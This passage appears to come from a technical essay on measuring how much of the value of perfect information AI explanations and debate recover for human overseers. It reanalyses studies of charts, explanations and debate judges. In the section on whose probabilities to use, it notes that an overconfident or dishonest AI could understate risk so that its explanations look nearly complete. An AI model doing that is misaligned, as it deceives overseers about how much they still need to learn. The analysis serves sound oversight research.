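When x is a yes-or-no fact, the regression just calculates two averages. In the deletion example, approving has an average value of about 10 in the draws where nobody uses the files and about −20 in the others. Rejecting always has a value of 0. The decider therefore approves in the 60% of draws where nobody uses the files and rejects in the rest, which again gives an average value of 6.

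Strong and colleagues tested the method on a model of two treatments in which one group of inputs was worth £841. With 10,000 draws, the regression took less than a second and gave £832, with a standard error of about £10. Nested simulation needed about 10 million runs for similar accuracy. Another group of inputs in this model was worth £536. Their separate values add up to £1,377, which is more than the £1,047 EVPI for all the inputs.

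The curve has to be flexible enough to fit the real pattern. A common type of regression adds up a separate curve for each input. For the two servers, both curves would be flat, so the estimated value of knowing both versions would be zero. Strong and colleagues recommend adding interaction terms when inputs may work in combination, and checking whether the differences between the data and the fitted curve still show a pattern. When there are too many inputs for interaction terms to be practical, they suggest Gaussian process regression, which is slower.

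The same approach works for imperfect information. Strong, Oakley and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information*, simulated the results of possible medical studies and regressed the payoffs on those results. Observing 60 patients to learn how often a treatment causes side effects was worth about $5,580, compared with $6,280 for knowing the rate exactly. The regression took 8 seconds, while nested simulation took nearly five days to reach similar precision. To estimate the value of an explanation to an ideal reader, a researcher could have the AI system explain each simulated case, then regress the payoffs on features of the explanation, such as the level of risk it states.

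### Bias from picking the highest estimate

The same error affects both the worthless files and nested simulation. When someone estimates the payoffs of several actions and takes the highest, they tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by luck. Jensen's inequality implies that the expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least as high as the true maximum.

*Simulation sample sizes for Monte Carlo partial EVPI calculations* (Oakley, Brennan and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with two treatments whose true values are 9,000 and 10,000. If a researcher estimates each from one noisy draw, the higher estimate averages about 10,400. With 100 draws for each, it averages almost exactly 10,000. In a nested simulation, only more inner draws reduce the bias; more outer draws make the estimate more precise but leave it biased. In the model with the £841 group, a third set of inputs was worth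 £248, but a simulation with 1,000 outer and 10 inner draws estimated its value at £352, mostly because of this bias.

Estimates of the EVPI itself tend to be too low, as Brennan and colleagues explain. The formula subtracts the value of deciding now from the value with perfect information. The value with perfect information has no bias, because it is an average of payoffs that the researcher knows exactly for each draw. But the value of deciding now is the highest of several estimated averages, so it tends to be too high. In the running example, 50 past cases would make the best uninformed policy look worth 0.6 on average instead of 0, and the EVPI would be too low by the same amount. With 500 cases, the bias would be only about 0.01.

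So the share tends to be too high when its denominator is a simulated EVPI, and too low when its denominator comes from nested simulation with few inner draws or from overfitted case files. Oakley and colleagues show how to estimate the bias from a pilot run of about 630 simulations and then choose the number of inner draws. In *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, Goda (2016) removes the bias with two estimators based on multilevel Monte Carlo, which starts from a rough simulation and adds corrections from finer ones.

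### Rare disasters

A few extreme cases can account for most of the value of information. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 causes a loss of 50,000 and every other proposal gains 10. Approving every proposal without review gains about 5 per proposal on average. The EVPI is also about 5 per proposal, all of it from blocking the one harmful proposal.

A simulation with 10,000 draws has a 37% chance of containing no disasters, in which case the estimated EVPI is 0. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one, in which case the estimate is correct. With two or more, blind rejection looks like the best uninformed policy and the estimate is about 10. A set of 500 real cases has a 95% chance of containing no disasters, which would make the estimated EVPI 0 and leave the share undefined.

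A researcher can reduce this noise by simulating many disasters and giving each one a small weight, so that together they still count as one case in 10,000. But the probability of a disaster is usually a guess, and the EVPI depends heavily on it. The EVPI is 2.5 if disasters happen once in 20,000 proposals and about 10 if they happen once in 5,000. Reporting results for ordinary and disastrous cases separately helps, as does showing how the total changes with the assumed probability.

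### Whose probabilities

Even without rare disasters, the accuracy of a simulated denominator depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose the AI system supplies those probabilities and puts the risk of harm at 2% when it is really 20%. Blind approval then appears to average 8.8 and perfect information 9.8, so the EVPI appears to be 1. If an experiment shows that the system's explanations improve on the best uninformed policy by 0.8, they would appear to recover 80% of the EVPI, when the true share is 10%. An overconfident or dishonest system can therefore make its explanations look nearly complete by understating how much the overseer has left to learn.

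The explainer should therefore not be the only source of the probabilities. A researcher can compare them with the outcomes of past cases, ask independent experts, and recalculate the share for several plausible values. The numerator and denominator should also use the same frequencies, or the share may reflect only the mismatch.

### Intervals for a ratio

Both parts of the share are estimates, so the share needs an interval that reflects the uncertainty in both. The bootstrap is one way to calculate it. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, and recalculates the whole share, including any grouping of files. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Guo and colleagues use 1,000 such samples for the intervals around their estimates of explanation value. If each participant makes several decisions, the researcher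 should resample participants instead of single decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The bootstrap can't account for a rare disaster that never occurred in the original data.

Fieller's method, named after the statistician E. C. Fieller, uses a formula instead. Let G be the estimated gain, V_after − V_before, and let D be the estimated gap, V_full − V_before. If the true share is r, then G − rD should be close to zero. The 95% interval contains every r for which

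(G − rD)² ≤ 1.96² · [Var(G) − 2r · Cov(G, D) + r² · Var(D)]

The variances and the covariance describe the sampling error in the two estimates. The covariance matters because V_before appears in both estimates, so if the control group does badly by chance, the gain and the gap will both look too large.

Suppose people get 50% of 500 decisions right without an explanation and 60% of another 500 right with one, and that they would get every decision right with perfect information. The explanation then recovers 10 of a possible 50 points, a share of 20%. Each group's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points and a margin of error of about 6.2. If we treat the possible gain as known, dividing the margin by 0.5 gives about 12 points on the share, or an interval of 8% to 32%. Fieller's method, which allows for uncertainty in the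 possible gain, gives 8% to 31%. Even with 1,000 decisions in total, we can't distinguish a nearly useless explanation from one that recovers almost a third of the possible gain.

Unequal payoffs widen the margin of error. The running example has a standard deviation of about 11, so 500 decisions in each group give a margin of about 1.4 on the gain, or 17 percentage points on a share with a denominator of 8. Halving the margin would take four times as many decisions.

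### When to report the two differences instead

The ratio is least reliable when the gap is small. Suppose people are right 95% of the time without an explanation and 96% with one, and the researcher estimates from 500 past cases that ideal use of the evidence would give the right answer 97% of the time. The estimated share is 50%. But with 500 decisions in each group, the gain is 1 point with a margin of error of 2.6 points, and the gap is 2 points with a margin of error of 2.4. Fieller's method then can't rule out any share, positive or negative.

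In this situation, the researcher should report the gain and the gap separately, each with its own interval. Readers can then see that there was little to gain and that the experiment was too small to show whether the explanation helped. The two should also be reported separately when the interval for the gap includes zero, or when the gap depends mainly on a guess about rare disasters or on probabilities that people dispute. To compare two explanations of the same decisions, the researcher needs only the gains, because the two shares have the same denominator.

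## Shares found in studies of charts, AI explanations and debate

Wu and colleagues applied their ratio to two published experiments in which people used charts to make decisions. Studies of AI explanations and debate usually report accuracy instead, but we can often calculate a share from it. If all mistakes are equally bad and full information would prevent them all, the share is the number of mistakes the explanation prevents, minus any new ones it causes, divided by the number people make without it.

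### Hiring a player

In a 2021 experiment by Kale, Kay and Hullman, participants managed a fantasy sports team and decided whether to hire a new player. Winning a game paid 3.17 million in play money, and the player cost 1 million. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player. With the player, the chance was one of eight higher values, which averaged 80.5%. Hiring was worthwhile only if it raised the chance above about 81.5%.

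Charts showed the team's predicted scores with and without the player. The researchers compared four designs: density curves, 95% intervals, dotplots in which each dot stands for an equally likely score, and animations that show one random score after another. They planned for 160 people per design, each making 16 decisions with the average scores marked on the chart and 16 without.

Wu and colleagues calculate that the best uninformed policy earns 1.57 million per decision and an ideal reader of any of the charts earns 1.77 million, so the charts' information is worth 0.20 million. The ideal reader still does not know who will win. Someone who knew the results both with and without the player in advance would average about 2.46 million, assuming the two results are independent. A perfect reading of the chart therefore recovers a little under a quarter of the EVPI.

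Participants' decisions earned more than the best uninformed policy with every design, and came fairly close to the ideal reader's 1.77 million. Marking the averages made little difference. These scores come from simulations based on a statistical model of the participants' choices, which removes some of the random variation in the original sample.

Hiring is a yes-or-no decision, so it can't separate belief loss from optimization loss. But participants also estimated how likely the team was to score higher with the new player than without. In this design, each estimate corresponds to a particular chance of winning, so Wu and colleagues could work out which decision it supported. Those decisions would have earned less than the ones participants actually made, but the calibrated score of the estimates was considerably higher.

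Participants had therefore taken in much of the information but had trouble expressing it as a probability. Belief loss was lowest with dotplots and highest with the animations, perhaps because people stopped watching too soon. Kale and colleagues had suggested that people might use different rules of thumb for judging probabilities and for making decisions, or that it might matter that the probability question was unpaid. Wu and colleagues point to the question itself, which asked for something harder to read from the charts than the chance of winning and less relevant to the decision. Scoring only the stated probabilities would have underestimated how much the charts had communicated.

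### Catching a bus

In a 2018 experiment, Fernandes and colleagues gave people 40 predictions of when a bus would arrive and asked when they would go to the stop. Participants earned coins for time spent on other activities beforehand and for time at their destination, and lost coins for each minute of waiting. These amounts differed between three scenarios. Anyone who missed the bus had to wait for the next one, about half an hour later. Some participants saw dotplots, curves or intervals, others read a sentence about the probabilities, and a control group saw only the average predicted arrival time.

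The original paper reported that, with a 50-dot plot, about 80% of decisions were worth more than 90% of the best possible payoff. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who ignored every prediction and always left at the same time could earn 90% to 96% of that payoff. The last two columns of the table convert percentages of the best payoff into shares of the value of available information.

| Scenario | Best uninformed policy (coins) | Ideal reader (coins) | Share at 90% of the ideal payoff | Share at 95% of the ideal payoff |
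|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,078.7 | 1,171.8 | −26% | 37% |
| 2 | 767.5 | 852.0 | −1% | 50% |
| 3 | 1,850.2 | 1,919.4 | −177% | −39% |

An average of 95% of the ideal payoff would be a fair result in the first two scenarios. In the third, people with that average would have done better to ignore the display.

People beat the uninformed policy with every display in all three scenarios, except with intervals in scenario 3, where they did slightly worse than it. Wu and colleagues find that people's choices reflected more than 80% of the available information in scenario 1, 65% in scenario 2 and 61% in scenario 3, except in the scenario 2 control group, where the share was 47%. The larger problem was optimization loss, meaning that people noticed that the predictions differed but did not adjust their departure times in the best way. This loss was largest for people who saw intervals and small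 for those who saw probability curves. Advice on how early to leave might therefore have helped more than a clearer display of the same prediction.

The two analyses disagree about which display was best. Fernandes and colleagues ranked the 50-dot plot first, based on the last of the 40 decisions. Wu and colleagues averaged over all the decisions and found that one of the text displays came first in every scenario, while the 50-dot plot came fourth, fourth and eighth out of ten. They could reproduce the original payoffs only to within 100 coins. Since the information was worth only 69 to 93 coins per decision, errors of that size could easily change the ranking.

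Participants also had little reason to try hard. Over all 40 decisions, reading the display perfectly instead of ignoring it would have earned them an extra 4 to 29 cents, depending on the scenario. In the hiring experiment, it would have earned participants an extra 51 cents, almost a third of what they could earn without looking at the charts.

Another difficulty with the ceiling is that, for the control group, it included information that participants had no realistic way to use. Every prediction in the experiment had a different average arrival time, so an ideal decider who knew the whole set of predictions, which participants did not, could identify each one from its average alone and do as well as someone who saw the full curve.

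### Highlighted words and similar examples

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two experiments on explanations of AI predictions. The first was Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw a heatmap highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI. Others saw two similar reviews as examples, or a heatmap highlighting randomly chosen words.

Guo and colleagues report the gains in accuracy but not the recovered shares. They say people's decisions without an explanation were worth about 0.1 more than the best uninformed policy, and that this is roughly a fifth of what an ideal reader of the reviews would gain over the same policy. The ideal reader's gain is therefore about 0.5, which leaves about 0.4 for explanations to recover.

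| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) | Approximate share of the remaining 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) | 25% |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) | 20% |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 18% |

These shares are rough because the denominator comes from rounded figures. The denominator also seems too large. Information can't be worth more than 0.5 on a yes-or-no question scored by accuracy, so an estimate this large implies that an ideal reader would catch almost every fake. If an ideal reader would catch fewer, the true shares are higher.

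The random heatmap is the more serious problem for crediting the explanations, because real highlighting improved accuracy by only 0.03 more than random highlighting, and the two intervals overlap. The choice of which words to highlight therefore accounts for about 8 percentage points of the 25% share, and possibly none. The rest may come from people reading more carefully when some of the text is highlighted, or trusting the AI more.

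An ideal decider who saw only people's unaided judgments and one of the two real kinds of explanation would recover 26% to 39% of the remaining 0.4. Actual participants, who also saw the review, recovered 20% to 25%. Even for an ideal decider, most of the remaining value was in the text of the reviews, and the explanations did little to help people find it.

In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to classify reviews of books and beers as positive or negative. They tested explanations written by experts, explanations of the AI's preferred answer, explanations of both possible answers, and a version that switched between the last two. The gains in accuracy were between 0.00 and 0.01 for books and between −0.02 and 0.00 for beers, so the shares were close to zero or negative whatever the exact ceiling. Explaining both answers for beer reviews did the clearest harm,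 changing accuracy by −0.02 (interval −0.03 to −0.01).

Guo and colleagues argue that this result was predictable. With one exception, the explanations contained almost nothing that would help an ideal decider who already knew what people had decided on their own. A small pilot study without explanations would have shown this before the full experiment. The researchers could then have chosen explanations that covered the information people were missing.

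### Auditing a model for toxic training data

Guo and colleagues also tested explanations of a model's internal workings. They trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and the other on harmless ones. The task was to read a prompt and its continuation and decide which model had written the continuation.

The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. A language model, Qwen3-14B, described each feature in a sentence or two. The same model then stood in for a human auditor and made the decisions, given descriptions of one to five of the most important features.

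The average gain in accuracy was zero with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. But for an ideal reader, the value of the explanation stopped growing at three features, where it reached about 96% of the value of the full evidence.

The fourth and fifth features were therefore redundant in theory, yet they doubled the gain. Perhaps they repeated the same clue in a form that was harder to miss. The auditor still fell well short of the ideal, but almost none of that shortfall was due to omission, since the explanation contained nearly all the information. It is uncertain whether human auditors would have the same trouble, because they may overlook different things than a language model does.

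### Debate with human judges

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can reach the right answer without being an expert. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. In one pair, about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research on them and then lost interest.

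Each participant chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater wrote three short arguments for its assigned side. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true, an arrangement researchers call consultancy.

Carro and colleagues report accuracy before and after people read a debate, so we can calculate the shares. They also ran two experiments in which people discussed the question in a group after reading the debate. These participants answered once between the debate and the discussion, and those answers provide further evidence about debate alone.

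| What people saw | People | Correct before | Correct after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (main experiment) | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |
| Debate (before a discussion with other people) | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Debate (before a discussion with two AI models) | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 8% |
| All debates combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 20% |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −5% |

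In the main experiment, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Fieller's method gives a 95% interval of 12% to 42% for the share. With the single adviser, 16 people corrected themselves and 18 were misled. The interval there is −41% to 21%, so the adviser may have helped a little, done harm or had no effect. For all the debates combined, the interval is 10% to 29%.

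The combined figure is the better guide to what debate achieved, because participants in the main experiment started with unusually poor answers. More than half of their 16-point gain only brought them up to 50%, which anyone can get by tossing a coin. Measured from that level, debate recovered 15% of the possible gain in the main experiment and 17% overall.

None of these figures separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking again, because no group answered twice without reading anything. The single-adviser group is a partial check, since its members also reconsidered and did not improve. But that adviser was designed to defend the false statement in about half of the sessions. A real adviser that chose its own position might be right much more often, and people could then get a high share by deferring to it.

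The single adviser raised people's confidence more than the debate did. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale for people who had the adviser, and from 58 to 68 for those who read a debate. Someone judging by confidence alone would have thought the adviser was more useful.

People may have applied some of what they learned to related questions. In a separate experiment, 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic, such as a later event in the history of supersonic flight. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, a difference equivalent to a share of 16%. The 58.4% accuracy was not significantly better than chance, and the questions may have differed in difficulty.

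Combining several judges' answers seems to help more. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, a share of 34%. Giving more weight to confident members raised the share to 36%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterward.

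### Balanced beliefs and equal payoffs

Carro and colleagues wanted about half the participants in each experiment to start with a mistaken view of the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never been built. When too many participants held one view, they dropped some of those participants' responses at random. The debate group ended up with 47 people who held the correct general view and 45 who did not.

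This balancing lowers the starting accuracy but has less effect on the share. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the correct general view, a share of 22%, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the mistaken view, a share of 31%. If four in five people had started with the correct view, overall accuracy would have risen from about 53% to 65%, a share of 25%. The gain would have fallen from 16 points to 12, but there would also have been fewer mistakes to correct.

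The single-adviser group was less balanced, with 48 people on the correct side and 32 on the other. Weighting the two sides equally leaves the share at −5%, because they did about equally badly.

The assumption of equal payoffs matters more. Suppose an overseer gains 10 by acting on a true statement, loses 50 by acting on a false one, and gets 0 by doing nothing. Acting is then worthwhile only if the overseer is more than 83% likely to be right. After a debate, people in the main experiment were right 57.6% of the time, so acting on every judgment would lose about 15 on average. Even among judgments with a confidence of at least 85, only 75% were correct. An overseer who knew these accuracy rates would therefore do nothing, and the debate would recover none of the value of perfect information.

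The confidence ratings would still be useful if mistakes cost less. If a wrong action lost 20 instead of 50, the overseer would need to be right two-thirds of the time to break even. Acting only on the most confident judgments would then gain an average of 2.5 per action, while acting on all of them would lose money.

### Debate with AI judges

A language model can also act as the judge, which would make debate cheap enough to use in training. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models and asked for their answers before and after reading them.

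| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −90% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest share in the table, but it gained only 3 points of a possible 7. Most of these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so the debate gave them little new information and exposed them to arguments against what they had learned. Earlier studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues found clearer benefits when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see.

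In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a format closer to the overseer's problem. One model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it thinks is false, and the judge can see the whole problem. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

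The study measures success by macro-F1, the average of one score for recognizing correct answers and one for recognizing wrong answers. Each score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of such answers it finds. A perfect judge scores 1. Dividing a gain by the distance from the starting score to 1 gives only a rough equivalent of the recovered share, because macro-F1 is not an average payoff.

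Adding a critic improved macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 for three of the five model pairs and had no detectable effect for the other two. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also varied the judge and its instructions but kept the proposals and critiques the same. The table compares a judge that saw only the proposed answer with one that also saw the critic's opening statement.

| Judge | Instructions | Answer only | Answer and critique | Gain as a share of the distance to 1 |
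|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 27% |

With the critique, all the judges performed almost equally well, but the share varied from 23% to 55% because some judges were much better than others without it. The original instructions told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer's defense, which seems to have made the smaller judge reject correct answers when it had no critique. A poorly instructed control group can therefore make an explanation look more valuable than it is. Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing.

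Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. The judges also checked less on their own when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts by one of them, gpt-oss-20B, 82% included independent checking without a critic, compared with 31% with one. Because the study covers only five pairs of models, these conditions are a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule.

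The successful cases would look better if endorsing a wrong answer lost more than endorsing a correct one gained, because most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged logic puzzles answered by Opus 4.6, the proportion of all puzzles on which it endorsed a wrong answer fell from 27.7% to 18.5%. If each wrong answer endorsed loses 50, this drop raises the average payoff by 4.6 per puzzle. The proportion of correct answers it wrongly rejected changed by less than 3 percentage points, which could lower the average payoff by at most 0.3 if each correct answer endorsed gains 10.

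### Pooling the results

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of them from people who received explanations. Guo and colleagues report that the explanations did not significantly improve decisions. All of these results predate the models in the debate studies.

Such a pooled average mixes tasks where explanations could help only a little, such as judging whether a beer review is positive, with tasks where they could help a lot, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. To separate them, a meta-analysis would need an estimate of each task's ceiling as well as people's accuracy with and without the explanation.

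## Treating uncertain values as a further unknown

The experiments on charts, hotel reviews and debate all score decisions by fixed payoffs, such as one point for each correct answer. Participants could be wrong about the facts, but the scoring rule defined a good outcome. A real overseer may have no such rule. Suppose an AI system proposes to answer a batch of customer complaints without a person reading them. Even if the overseer knew every answer would be correct, they might be unsure whether they value the time saved more than the personal contact lost.

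The simplest way to allow for uncertain values is to assume that the overseer has settled values but does not know them precisely. The values are then another unknown, θ, alongside the state s, and the payoff of an action a becomes u(a, s, θ). The overseer gives each possible θ a probability, as they do for each state.

### Facts alone, values alone, and both

In the running example, suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the overseer's values give a safe approval +10, as before (view A), and a 0.3 probability that they give it −5 (view B). A harmful approval is still −50 and a rejection 0 on both views, and whether the proposal is safe has no bearing on which view is the overseer's. There are now three versions of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

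- facts alone = E_s[maxₐ E_θ[u(a, s, θ)]] − maxₐ E[u(a, s, θ)]
- values alone = E_θ[maxₐ E_s[u(a, s, θ)]] − maxₐ E[u(a, s, θ)]
- both = E[maxₐ u(a, s, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s, θ)]

Each formula subtracts the value of deciding now. A safe approval is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 on average, so blind approval averages 0.8 × 5.5 − 0.2 × 50 = −5.6. Rejecting averages 0, so the overseer should reject.

If the overseer learns only the facts, they approve the safe proposals and average 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4. If they learn only their values, they should still reject every proposal, because approving without the facts averages −2 on view A and −14 on view B. If they learn both, they approve when the proposal is safe and their values match view A, for an average of 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6.

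An explanation that conveys every fact therefore recovers 4.4 / 5.6, or 79%, of the EVPI. The missing 1.2 (0.8 × 0.3 × 5) comes from safe proposals that the overseer approves but would reject if they knew their own values. Recovering it takes help with values as well as the facts, and help with values alone would have been worthless. A researcher who assumed view A would put the EVPI at 8 and score the same explanation at 100%.

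The two separate values do not add up to the joint one, and the difference can go either way:

| Chance of harm | Chance of view A | Facts alone | Values alone | Both | Share recovered by the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 6.8 | 0 | 7.2 | 94% |
| 20% | 70% | 4.4 | 0 | 5.6 | 79% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0% |
| 10% | 70% | 4.95 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 79% |

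When view A has only a 30% chance, even a safe approval loses 0.5 on average, so a complete account of the facts doesn't change the decision. As with the software versions of the two servers, learning the facts or the values is useful only if the overseer learns both. When the chance of harm is only 10%, an overseer who holds view A can approve without checking, so knowing their values is worth something by itself. Learning the facts alone and learning the values alone are then worth a total of 7.75, more than the 6.3 that learning both together is worth.

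Help with values can matter more when the facts are incomplete. If the explanation only marks proposals as "clear" or "flagged", with the same error rates as before, an ideal reader who doesn't know their own view averages 2.96, or 53% of the 5.6. One who knows it averages 4.34, or 78%. This gain of 1.38 is larger than the 1.2 that the same knowledge adds when the facts are fully known, because a reader who knows they hold view B also avoids the harmful proposals marked "clear".

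Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, shows that being less sure what one wants can make facts either less or more valuable. In one example, a person chooses between two options that lead to two different rewards, without knowing which leads to which. If the person will value one reward at 1 and the other at 0, but has no idea which, finding out where each option leads is worth nothing. If they know which reward they prefer, it is worth 0.5. In another example, the person either values both rewards at 1 or values them at 0 and 2. The more certain they are that the rewards are equally good, the less the facts are worth, because it matters less which reward they get.

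### Learning one's own values by choosing

Standard decision theory lets people revise their probabilities when they get new information, but not their utilities, as Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility*. In the 1970s, they had proposed a theory that lets people revise their utilities too.

For a single choice with no chance to learn, the theory changes nothing, because the overseer can replace the uncertain payoff of a safe approval with its average, 5.5, and choose as if that were certain. The theory matters when there are several choices and people learn what they like from the early ones. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this kind of exploration as an investment that yields information.

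Houlding's main example is someone who is choosing a piece of fruit for lunch and has never eaten a banana. An apple is worth 1. A banana is worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, an average of 0.9, so for a single lunch the person should take the apple. Over three lunches, three apples are worth 3. If eating one banana reveals how much the person values bananas, starting with it is worth 0.9 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.3. If the first taste is a correct guide only 70% of the time, starting with the banana is worth about 3.02, barely more than three apples.

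An overseer could also approve a proposal to find out whether they like the result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the overseer holds view A, and ten similar proposals are coming, all known to be safe. Approving the first one loses 0.5 on average. If the result reveals which view they hold, they gain an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 on each of the other nine, or 27 in total. An explanation that recovers nothing on a single proposal can therefore be valuable over a series, because it shows which proposals are safe to try.

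Uncertainty about values can also be a reason to delay an irreversible decision. In another of Houlding's examples, a person can keep an unreliable machine for three periods or replace it once, at a cost of 1.5 now, 1 in the second period or 0.5 in the third. They know how unreliable it is but not how much that will bother them. Keeping it costs about 0.51 per period on average, so someone who treated this average as certain would replace the machine immediately. The better plan is to keep it for one period and then replace it only if the trouble is worse than expected, which reduces the average total cost from 1.5 to about 1.4.

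### Asking people what they want

Medicine has a similar problem when one treatment policy covers patients with different preferences. In 2007, the health economists Anirban Basu and David Meltzer proposed the expected value of individualized care, which compares giving each patient the treatment best for them with giving everyone the treatment best on average. The formula is the same as for values alone, except that the probabilities describe how preferences vary across a population instead of one person's uncertainty about their own.

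In the running example, suppose that 70 of every 100 overseers hold view A and 30 hold view B, and that everyone knows the facts. A single policy of approving all safe proposals is worth 5.5 per safe proposal. Letting each overseer follow their own view is worth 7. The value of individualizing the decision is therefore 1.5 per safe proposal, or 1.2 per proposal overall.

The usual way to learn someone's values is to ask, but a full interview can take hours. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses the value of information to choose which questions to ask. The method starts from a probability distribution over a person's utilities, estimated from the preferences of similar people. A question's value is the expected value of sample information, with the answer as the signal. The program asks the question with the highest value, updates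 the distribution, and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from acting on what it has learned falls below a chosen threshold.

Each question is a standard gamble, in which the person chooses between getting an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has value 1 and the worst has value 0, someone who prefers the certain outcome values it at more than p.

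Chajewska and colleagues applied the method to prenatal testing, where the procedures that detect Down's syndrome also increase the risk of miscarriage. Doctors had often applied one set of values to everyone, which led to the advice to test all women over 35. The researchers used a model with 108 outcomes and the preferences of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. They estimated the distribution of preferences from four-fifths of the women and tested the method on the rest.

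| Stopping rule | Average number of questions | Average loss in utility | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover women of different ages. A few questions were usually enough because most of a person's preferences don't affect the decision. But the looser rule sometimes led to a poor recommendation, as the largest loss shows. The answers came from the recorded preferences, and Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that many people answer such questions inconsistently. Their method tends to select questions far from the person's point of indifference, where people answer most reliably.

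Choosing one question at a time can fail, however. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The person values two neighboring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, but the program does not know which two they like. It can choose an even gamble between any two neighbors or a safe option worth about 0.75.

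If the program asks about one outcome and learns that the person likes it, there are still two possible pairs. Gambling on one of them is worth an average of 0.725, less than the safe option's 0.75. No single answer can change the decision, so each question on its own has a value of zero and the program asks nothing. But two or three accurate answers would identify the pair and raise the payoff to 0.95, and Boutilier deducts only 0.02 from the payoff for each question. He therefore treats the interview as a sequence of decisions and plans several questions ahead. This is hard to compute, and his early version sometimes asked pointless questions because it could only approximate the value of continuing.

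The same mistake is possible with the overseer. Before the AI system has explained the facts, a question about values appears to be worth nothing, so a system that judged each question by its immediate value would not ask it. But the answer is worth 1.2 once the overseer knows the facts.

### Scoring an explanation without probabilities over values

All these methods need a probability for each possible set of values. When nobody can supply these probabilities, a researcher can calculate the share for each payoff function in a plausible class and report the range or the lowest share.

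Guo and colleagues do this for yes-or-no states with V-shaped scoring rules. Let s be 1 if the proposal is harmful and 0 if it is safe. Each rule has a threshold μ, called the kink, which is the risk of harm at which the overseer switches from approving to rejecting. For kinks up to one half, the payoffs are:

- approve: ½ − ½ · (s − μ) / (1 − μ)
- reject: ½ + ½ · (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

Approving a harmful proposal is then 1 worse than rejecting it, and rejecting a safe one is μ / (1 − μ) worse than approving it. With a kink of one in six, rejecting a safe proposal is 0.2 worse, giving the same five-to-one ratio as the running example. For kinks above one half, the rule is a mirror image. The name comes from the graph of the best expected payoff against the estimated risk, which falls until the risk reaches μ and then rises.

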